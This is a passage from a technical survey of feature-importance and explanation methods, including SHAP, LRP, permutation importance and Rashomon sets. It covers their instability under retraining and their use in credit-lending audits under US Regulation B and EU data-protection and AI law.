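Haufe and colleagues (2024) trace these problems to how researchers develop explanation methods. Researchers usually start with an algorithm and then look for uses, so the algorithm defines the "importance" it measures. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and then test methods on data for which the correct answer is known.

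Haufe and colleagues propose one formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a nonzero score only to features statistically associated with the outcome. SHAP, LRP and the weights of a linear model all lack it. The requirement is meant for people who want to learn about the data, such as a scientist looking for genes related to a disease. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs has a different problem, and they accept that no single explanation can serve both.

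The developer's problem is a good reason to report suppressors. If the heartbeat sensor fails and always reads 0, the model's average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting 0. If an engineer removes the sensor because its corrected value is zero, even the best retrained model has an error of 0.5. Wilming and colleagues agree that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but argue that interpreting that influence properly requires considering the training data.

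A suppressor also carries information about the outcome once the other inputs are known. If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, z must be −1. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) therefore distinguishes whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own from whether it is associated with the outcome given the other features. Retraining the model without the feature helps answer the second question. In the guide's data on daily bike rentals, this method indicates that season, temperature and wind speed, among others, add information that the remaining features lack. Permutation importance doesn't support the same conclusion, because a feature can score highly through its correlation with other features.

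The statistical association property can also exclude features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is the product of two independent inputs that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither input predicts it alone. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a product of two inputs to argue that scoring features one at a time isn't enough.

### True to the model or true to the data

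The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP raises the same issue. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model ignores, as it did with property tax, so Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal SHAP. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose.

The first example is a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, based on data about 25,535 people. The model uses waist circumference but not body mass index. If body mass index is on the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP credits it too.

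Their second example is a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. But an applicant who wants a different decision from this model still needs to know which inputs change its output.

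In the third example, a scientist wants to learn about biology rather than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a lasso model, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it assigned some importance to genes that the model did not use.

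Switching to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, let marginal SHAP find about as many of the true genes as the conditional calculation did. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist may therefore do better to choose a suitable model than to use a more complicated explanation.

An explanation that is "true to the data" can still credit a feature that isn't associated with the outcome. Conditional SHAP does this in the sensor example, where it gives the heartbeat half of the credit in two of the four cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions "a source of controversy".

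### Importance and causation

Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal SHAP covers only the numbers entered into the program, not the person's real characteristics. It therefore requires no assumptions about causes outside the computer, but for the same reason marginal SHAP can't show what would happen if an applicant's real income rose. Conditional SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns an applicant's income, which is also different from the effect of raising that income.

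Martin and Haufe illustrate the problem with a test for diabetes. Some patients have ignored their doctor's instructions and eaten breakfast, and their blood glucose follows this formula:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

Without noise, a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate and a patient with diabetes who ate none would both have a reading of 125. For a given reading, diabetes is therefore less likely in a patient who ate a larger breakfast, so a high carbohydrate intake counts as evidence against it in Shapley values based on the conditional probability of diabetes. This is correct for diagnosis, but eating a large breakfast doesn't protect anyone from diabetes.

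A high glucose reading is good evidence of diabetes, so it gets a positive attribution. But diabetes causes the high reading, so a drug that lowered glucose just before the test would lower the predicted risk without curing the diabetes.

When Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, scores one feature, it treats the others as set by an experimenter rather than observed by a doctor. A glucose level set by an experimenter gives no information about diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally can't provide. Even these scores don't measure the effect of changing each input, because glucose still gets a positive score as evidence of the disease.

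*Causal Shapley Values* also uses a causal diagram, but it explains effects on the prediction rather than on the outcome. For a linear model with two correlated inputs, the method gives the marginal values if the correlation comes from a common cause, and the conditional values if the inputs influence each other. The same data can fit both diagrams, so the attributions depend on which diagram the analyst chooses.

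Finding out whether a higher income would make an applicant more likely to repay requires an experiment or well-supported assumptions about what causes repayment.

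## Do the scores survive retraining, resampling and small changes to the input?

An importance score can change for four reasons: someone retrains the model, the calculation involves random draws, the analyst picks different background data, or the input itself changes slightly. They affect the main kinds of score differently:

| What changes | Coefficients, connection weights, tree gain | SHAP | LRP |
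|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Change | Changes | Changes |
| Random draws in the calculation | No effect | Changes KernelSHAP, not TreeSHAP | No effect |
| The background data | No effect, unless standardised | Changes | Uses none |
| The input, slightly | No effect | Changes | Changes |

Parameter-based scores are therefore easy to reproduce for a given model. Their weak point is retraining, and collinearity is the main reason.

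### Collinearity

Collinearity is strong correlation between input features, which lets a model use either in place of the other. Suppose that an outcome equals x1 + 0.8 × x2 plus random noise, and that each feature has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates the two coefficients by ordinary least squares from n cases. If the noise has standard deviation s and the features have correlation r, the variance of the difference between the estimated coefficients is

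2s² / (n(1 − r))

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this standard result to show how collinearity upsets rankings. With s = 1 and n = 100, it gives:

| Correlation r | Typical error in the difference | Typical error in the sum | Chance of ranking x2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 44% |

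The two features' combined contribution can be estimated well from the data, but how to divide it between them can hardly be estimated at all. At r = 0.99, one sample could easily give coefficients of 1.7 and 0.1, and another 0.4 and 1.4. The predictions of these two models typically differ by only about 0.2, much less than the noise in the outcomes, so comparing their accuracy would barely distinguish them. More data help, but slowly, and reducing the 44% to 8% takes 10,000 cases instead of 100.

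SHAP has the same problem. In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times the feature's spread, so if both features have the same spread, SHAP ranks them wrongly exactly as often as the coefficients do.

Conditional SHAP values change much less between the two models than marginal SHAP values do. For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, marginal SHAP gives the features 1.7 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.4 and 1.4 in the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature about 0.9 in both models, because knowing one feature almost reveals the other. The order of the features still flips, but conditional SHAP no longer shows which feature the model uses.

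### The Rashomon set

A Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. It is named after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues define it as all models of a chosen type whose average error exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount ε.

Model reliance is the error ratio from the scrambling test, and model class reliance is the range from its lowest to its highest value across this set of good models. If the lowest value is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much.

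In the example with r = 0.99, the best possible model has an average squared error of 1. A model that ignores x1 and gives x2 a coefficient of 1.8 has an error of 1.02, and one that ignores x2 and gives x1 a coefficient of 1.8 has an error of 1.013. With ε = 0.02, both models belong to the Rashomon set. Scrambling x1 leaves the first model's error unchanged but multiplies the second's by 7.4, so reliance on x1 within the set ranges from none to very heavy. An analyst who trained only one model would report a single value from this range.

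The range depends on ε and on the type of model, and it can be hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear and kernel-based models and left neural networks as an open problem. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every good decision tree with few splits, so an analyst can measure each tree's reliance and take the minimum and maximum.

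Separate ranges for each feature also don't show how features substitute for one another. In the example, x1 and x2 can each have a reliance of 1, but never in the same good model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on every feature.

The range itself can change with the training sample. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that replacing even one observation can change an importance estimate. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, from the 2023 paper of the same name, therefore draws many random resamples of the data, finds the Rashomon set for each and collects a feature's importance across all of them. This produces a distribution of importance for each feature, and the method works with almost any importance score.

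A feature ranking from a single decision tree can be a fair guide to the ranking from many trees or a useless one, and an analyst can't tell which without looking at other trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by the effect of leaving each one out, and compared rankings based on 1, 100 and 10,000 trees using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a dataset about bank customers, the τ with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for a single tree and 0.64 for 100 trees. On a diabetes dataset, it was already 0.71 for a single tree.

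### No ranking can satisfy every model

Caraker and colleagues turn the disagreement between good models into an impossibility theorem. It concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- Faithful: if a model's scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

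The theorem assumes that the set contains two models that rank some pair of features, say income and savings, in opposite orders. The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above savings. A stable ranking must then do so for every model. But one of the models scores savings higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking puts savings above income.

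This proof uses no property specific to SHAP, so it also holds when the scores are coefficient sizes, tree gain or permutation importance. Switching to a parameter-based score therefore does not avoid the result.

The core of the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, since one fixed ranking can't match two conflicting rankings. Caraker and colleagues call this version "trivially impossible" when they compare it with Arrow's theorem on voting. The theorem's importance depends on how often the assumption holds. They argue that it must hold when two features play symmetric roles in the data, because swapping the two inputs of a good model then gives another model that is just as good and ranks the two features in the opposite order.

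Their numerical results need more assumptions. The 50% figure for how often two features change order holds only if they are equally important. In gradient boosting, which trains trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, a feature that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The ratio of its score to that of its correlated partner is 1/(1 − r²), where r is their correlation, if scores are proportional to the number of splits and the splits follow an idealised pattern. At r = 0.9 the formula predicts a split-count ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6.

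Caraker and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the results follow from the assumptions but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. The core theorem requires none of these extra assumptions.

### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

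The survey presents 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But 20 models can also flag a pair whose true rate is below 10%. By the survey's own calculation, a pair with a true rate of only 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If the pairs were independent, a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable. A single unstable pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, even if both features are near the bottom of the ranking. The survey therefore shows that some reordering is common, but not that the leading features usually change.

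Correlation alone doesn't make two features swap order in an importance ranking. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet no correlated pair was unstable, because age contributed about three times as much as credit history length.

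On the breast cancer data, 41% of all pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP, compared with 91% under permutation importance and 92% under an approximate version of SAGE. Nearly all pairs unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, which suggests that the data and the models are the main cause of the instability.

Boosted trees trained without random subsampling give identical rankings for every seed, but the underlying instability remains. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the cases, some pairs of features still changed order about half the time.

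### What the theorem means for a fairness audit

An auditor might test whether a lender's model relies on postcode, which can stand in for race, by checking whether postcode ranks above income in importance. Caraker and colleagues show that if the two features are strongly correlated and about equally important, their order is close to random, so two auditors who each train their own copy of the model would reach opposite conclusions about half the time. The same instability can affect the reasons a lender gives to rejected applicants.

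The result applies to audits of a training procedure, or of a model that the lender keeps retraining. Two auditors who examine the same finished model with an exact method will get the same ranking. It also applies only when the auditor asks which feature ranks higher. An auditor who asks whether the model uses postcode at all can ignore the order, because both features can have large scores in every model.

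### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend a method they call DASH, which trains at least 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. It gives up completeness for stability. In simulations with correlated features, it reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

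The number of models needed grows quickly as two features become more alike. To keep the flip rate at 5%, it is about

2.7 × (standard deviation of the difference in scores)² / (average difference)²

For the two measures of tumour size, the average difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models. With averaging over 25 models, the pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was probably only one average.

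Averaging over seeds removes only the randomness of training. In the regression example, ordinary least squares always gives the same coefficients on the same 100 cases, so the average of 25 runs has the same 44% chance of the wrong order as a single run. Only new data would reduce that chance. The stability score in Kim and colleagues' φ-table has a similar limit. They compute it by resampling the cases used for the explanation while keeping the model fixed, so a high score doesn't show that the result would survive retraining.

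The average also describes a group of models, while the lender uses only one. If half of the models rely on income and half on savings, the average scores the two equally, even if the lender's own model ignores savings. Caraker and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs to debug a particular model should report its own scores next to the average and warn that those scores are unstable.

### Are single cases less stable than averages?

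The theorem and survey concern global rankings. Caraker and colleagues add that rankings for single cases are at least as unstable on average, so a test of global scores, if anything, understates the instability of local ones. They argue that averaging over cases reduces the variation between models without changing the gap between two features.

The second half of that argument often fails. Many applicants are far from average on one feature and close to it on the other, which in a linear model makes the gap between their SHAP values larger than the global gap. For the regression example with bell-shaped features, comparing the order given by the estimated coefficients with the order given by the true ones yields:

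| Correlation r | Global order wrong | Single-case order wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 44% | 41% |

Local rankings are more stable here at every level of correlation, though the advantage almost disappears at 0.99, where nearly every case has similar values of x1 and x2. These results are averages, and individual cases vary widely. At r = 0.9, the order is wrong only about 4% of the time for a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, but about half the time for a case whose two values are almost equal in size. An auditor who needs to rely on one explanation should test that case across several models.

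### Noise in the calculation

SHAP values can vary even when the model and the case stay the same, because most software compares the case with a random sample of background data. Under the lender's formula, the applicant's true values are −30 points for income and −12 for credit history. With a background of 100 applicants, the typical error is 5 points for income and 3 for credit history, and the order almost never changes. With a background of 10, the typical errors are about 16 and 9 points, and credit history ranks above income in about one sample in six.

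In models with more features of similar importance, 100 background cases may not be enough. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit data, in which a neural network classified an applicant as a bad risk with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three features were loan size, loan duration and existing credit lines. In another run on the same network and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

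Hwang and colleagues then separated the two sources of variation on four datasets and five types of model. They either retrained the model five times with the explanation settings fixed, or kept the model and drew five different backgrounds of 100 cases. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 cases, and the explanation caused more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000. A likely reason is that more training data pins down the model, while a background of 100 cases is no more precise than before. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. (The second source also includes some noise from KernelSHAP's random choice of feature sets, which the experiment couldn't fully control.)

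Whether the scores appear stable also depends on how stability is measured. The total distance between two sets of SHAP values was often small even when the top features differed, because a small change can reorder features with similar values.

Caraker and colleagues found that sampling noise mattered much less in their breast cancer data. When they explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 cases per sample and 4% with 200. Retraining the network made 87% of pairs unstable. The dataset has only 569 cases, which fits the pattern Hwang and colleagues found. The scores were also averages over many cases, and averaging hides much of this noise. For example, if a background sample has unusually high incomes, the SHAP values of high earners shrink and those of low earners grow, and the two errors largely cancel in the mean absolute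 value.

A larger background sample reduces the noise but takes more computation. A shortcut is to use k-means clustering to summarise the data as a few typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes repeated runs agree better, but that the values can differ sharply from those calculated with all the training data. The summary is a different background, so the values explain each prediction relative to a different baseline.

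Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, test how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They explain the same case 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They then measure the distance between these distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The k-stability of a case is the largest k for which the top k features are all at least 0.9 apart. If k is 3, the order of the top three features is reliable, but the order of the rest may be chance.

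On four datasets, SHAP usually did better than LIME. With a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases. On two of the datasets, SHAP's values were practically identical in every run. That is only possible if the background data stay the same between runs, so the test leaves out the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured by redrawing the background data. Conti and colleagues also point out that a method returning the same arbitrary numbers every time would get the highest possible k.

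### Small changes to the input

Local attributions can change sharply after a small change in the input. In the example network, moving x1 from −0.01 to 0.01 leaves the output unchanged, but the plain gradient for x1 goes from −1 to 1. Gradient times input is 0.01 in both cases, and the SHAP value also stays the same.

Researchers usually test whether scores survive small changes to the input by adding a little noise to an image and comparing the attribution maps. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that such tests often attribute a fault of the network to the explanation. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of one image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, although they looked almost the same. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the network treats two images differently, a faithful explanation should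 differ too. Similarly, if a decision tree splits at an income of $50,000, two applicants on either side of the split can have almost equal incomes but very different SHAP values, because the model treats them differently.

Under their alternative, two inputs are similar only if they are close and the network gives them similar scores for the predicted class. For each image, they trained a small image generator to produce such neighbours, then measured the average distance between the neighbours' attributions and those of the original image. They compared methods including LRP, DeepLIFT (which is related to SHAP) and Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they used a well-trained network and a poorly trained one. On the digits, these were 99% and 69% accurate.

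The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, while older measures often didn't. On the photographs, for example, an older measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. This supports the claim that the older tests partly measure the network.

A consistent order doesn't prove that the new measure is right, though. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately counted inputs as neighbours even when the network's scores for them differed widely, as long as the class stayed the same. Two inputs can also get the same output for different reasons. If the loan applicant earned $3,000 more and had one year less of credit history, her score would still be 550, but her SHAP values for income and credit history would correctly change from −30 and −12 to −24 and −18. Because the measure is a plain distance, a method could also improve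 its result by halving all its attributions.

The most robust methods were not the most faithful. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image, came second for robustness but last on a deletion test of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but did better on the deletion test. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a general trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. Some trade-off seems likely for methods like SmoothGrad, because the averaging that makes a map steadier also mixes in how the network responds to images other than the one being explained.

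## Which measure does an audit need, and how well have they worked?

An auditor usually has to answer a particular question about a model, and no importance score answers every question. Five questions are common:

| Audit question | Scores from parameters | Averaged local attributions | Local attributions | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a forbidden input? | Can prove that it doesn't | Can suggest that it does | Can suggest that it does | Parameters and data-processing code, to prove absence |
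| What drives the model overall? | A ranking that depends on the scale | How far each input moves predictions on the chosen cases | Little | Parameters, or many runs on typical cases |
| Why did the lender refuse this person? | Enough only for additive models, together with her data | Nothing about her | Each input's contribution, compared with chosen cases | Her data, comparison cases and model runs |
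| Does the model rely on a proxy for race or sex? | Whether it uses the suspected proxy | Each input's part in the gap between groups | Whether the proxy counted against one person | Model runs and each applicant's group |
| Does the model use a shortcut in the data? | Rarely helpful for images | Groups of similar maps | Candidates to test | Test cases that the auditor can alter |

### Does the model use a forbidden input?

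In US lending this is a legal question. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Under the regulation's official commentary, most recently revised in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age but no other protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion.

Parameters can provide the strongest evidence that a model ignores an input. If no path leads from the input to the output, the input can't affect any prediction. In a linear model, this means the input's coefficient is zero. In a collection of trees, it means that no tree splits on the input, and in a neural network, that every route from the input to the output passes through a weight of zero. A SHAP value of zero for every applicant is weaker evidence because it covers only the values in the data, as the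 unused promotional code showed.

The auditor has to trace the path from the application form rather than from the model's first layer. Suppose the lender's software replaces a missing income with the average income for the applicant's sex. The model has no input for sex, but sex now changes the score of anyone who leaves the income box empty. The auditor also has to confirm that the file being examined is the model the lender runs.

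Training rarely leaves a neural network's weights at exactly zero, so an auditor may have to show that an input's effect is negligible rather than absent. For relu networks, the auditor can multiply the absolute weights along each path from the input to the output and add up the products. Changing the input can't change the output by more than this total times the size of the change. In the example network, the totals are 2 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. If a yes/no input for sex had a total of 0.01 points, changing it couldn't change anyone's score by more than 0.01 points. Connection weights can't provide this guarantee because positive and negative paths can cancel. In deep networks, the total is usually too large to be useful because it is calculated as if every path were active and all paths changed the output in the same direction.

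An auditor who can only run the model can test whether it uses an applicant's recorded sex by changing that input, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. If any score changes, the model uses that input. Unchanged scores can't prove that it doesn't, but if the scores of 300 randomly chosen applicants stay the same, the auditor can be 95% confident that the change would affect fewer than 1% of applicants. SHAP needs more runs and adds little to this test, and conditional SHAP is unsuitable because it can assign importance to an input that the model ignores.

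Age needs a different test. Regulation B forbids a scoring system to assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older. Part of the definition compares older applicants with whichever younger age group the lender favours most. Suppose a model treats age as follows:

| Age | Share of applicants | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 40% | 0 |
| 30 to 61 | 50% | 30 |
| 62 or older | 10% | 20 |

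The average is 17 points, so SHAP gives a 70-year-old +3 for her age. This value is correct, but the regulation requires a comparison with the most favoured group, which gets 10 points more than she does. Using applicants aged 30 to 61 as the background data would give the right answer.

### What drives the model overall?

Chen, Ye and Ye (2022) write in *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* that regulators and managers ask this question to judge whether a model is adequate and fair. The paper's method for neural networks scores each input by the square root of its average squared slope, then scales the scores to add up to 100. On the example network, x1 gets 74 and x2 gets 26. Like a coefficient, a slope depends on the input's unit, so the analyst has to put the inputs on a common scale first.

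On April 17, 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" once, as a practical way to check a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate. It doesn't name any measure or set an accuracy standard for one. It also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes and having independent experts challenge the model.

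The guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

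Many banks buy their models from vendors. The new guidance acknowledges that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but still recommends that banks validate the model and monitor its results. A bank that can't see inside the model can't read its coefficients or tree gain. It can still use permutation importance or mean absolute SHAP if the vendor lets it run the model on enough cases.

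If two inputs are strongly correlated, which one ranks as more important may depend on chance during training. An auditor who wants to know what drives a lender's models in general should therefore report the two inputs' combined importance, and divide it between them only if the division stays about the same after retraining.

### Why did the lender refuse this person?

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. It isn't enough to cite "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's commentary adds several details:

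- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear.

Coefficients alone can't supply these reasons because they are the same for every applicant. Chen, Ye and Ye suggest using the slope at the applicant's own values. That slope shows what would raise the score but doesn't explain why the score is low. In the lender's formula, the slopes are also 2 and 6 for everyone, so a rich applicant with a short credit history would get the same explanation as a poor one with a long history.

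The commentary's two methods compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a reference group. In an additive model, this comparison is exactly marginal SHAP with the reference group as background data. In a model with interactions, a factor has no points of its own, so neither method applies. SHAP is a natural extension, and the commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. But it doesn't mention SHAP, and similarity is hard to establish when the original methods give no results to compare against.

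The reasons a lender gives can depend on how it applies SHAP. It should explain the number it compares with the pass mark, since SHAP can rank the inputs differently for a score and for a probability computed from that score. It should also add up the SHAP values of columns that describe the same thing. If five columns about late payments contribute −8 points each and income contributes −30, income ranks first among the columns, but the late-payment columns together contribute −40.

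Rules outside the model need separate treatment because an attribution for the credit score can't reveal them. For example, if a lender automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to disclose the bankruptcy.

The CFPB once had guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, it said that lenders must give specific reasons however complicated the algorithm is. It also warned that explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders couldn't rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

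The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau won't enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The withdrawal mainly removed the bureau's explicit warning about explanation methods. The duty itself remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments left the section on reasons for refusal unchanged. The commentary on the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, still states that ticking the closest reason isn't enough if the lender used a different factor.

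### What EU law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how.

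The Court also held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the lender's linear formula, the coefficients show this directly. For most other models, the lender has to run the model again with different data, because SHAP values don't reliably show the effect of a small change to the data.

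If a company believes that the information includes a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An authority may therefore see parameters that the applicant does not see.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness:

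| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The developer | The organisation that uses the system |
| Who benefits | Organisations that use the system | People affected by a decision |
| What it requires | A system whose output users can interpret, with instructions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, whereas the GDPR's right is limited to fully automated decisions. Neither provision specifies an explanation method.

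Article 13 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the schedule shortly before then. The new date for credit scoring and most other listed uses is December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general start date of August 2, 2026 still holds for provisions without their own date. On this reading, Article 86 already applies. But the article that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

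Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires developers to disclose that feature rankings are unstable, because this is a "known and foreseeable" circumstance. The clause they cite covers circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, but retraining can reorder features without changing accuracy. Their argument is stronger when the developer supplies the rankings to help users interpret the system, because the instructions must also include information relevant to explaining its output.

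### Tests of credit explanation tools

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test explanation tools on models that predict credit card default. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), covers tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks.

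To test whether a tool had found the real reasons for a rejection, they changed the features it named and measured how much the predicted risk fell. They then compared this with the effect of changing randomly chosen features. Some tools found features with a strong effect even in complex models, but quality varied widely and no tool was best on every test. The tools that did well on this test also tended to agree with one another.

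Changing only the few features a tool identified was often not enough to turn a rejection into an approval. The reasons could still be correct, because an applicant can fall short on a dozen factors, and the four largest may make up less than half of her shortfall. Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons for a rejection, but not to explain how to get approved. A lender that wants to give useful advice, or the kind of information the EU court suggested, has to search for changes that would reverse the decision.

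The test is a form of deletion, so its results depend on the values that replace the deleted features. It also measures whether the named features matter to the model, not whether applicants understand the explanation or can act on it.

### Does the model rely on a proxy?

A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. Parameters show whether a model uses the postcode, but not how closely postcode and race are related among applicants. To measure that, the auditor needs to know each applicant's race. US lenders can't ask about race except for mortgages and in a few other cases, so auditors often estimate it from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

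With this information, an auditor can use SHAP values to divide the gap between two groups' average scores among the features. Each applicant's SHAP values add up to the difference between her score and the average score. So if the auditor averages each feature's SHAP values within each group, the differences between the two groups' averages add up exactly to the gap. In a linear model, a feature's part of the gap is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's averages in the two groups. The auditor must keep the signs, because mean absolute SHAP values would hide which group a feature favours.

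A feature that accounts for much of the gap between groups isn't necessarily just a proxy for group membership. Income, for example, may differ between groups and still predict repayment within each group. It helps to also test whether the suspected feature predicts repayment among people of the same group with similar values for the other inputs. If it doesn't, its predictive value probably came from revealing the group.

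Removing a proxy may not help much. FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers found that tools could identify features that contributed to gaps between groups, but dropping them often reduced the gaps only slightly and made predictions worse. Automated searches through many alternative models found better combinations of accuracy and fairness. Dropping features probably helped so little because a retrained model can recover much of the missing information from correlated inputs. Deleting a protected trait itself can even increase a model's dependence on it, if the model was using the trait as a suppressor.

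Retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated features. An auditor should therefore estimate how much a suspected proxy contributes to the gap, and check whether the estimate stays similar across retrained models, rather than rely on the feature's rank.

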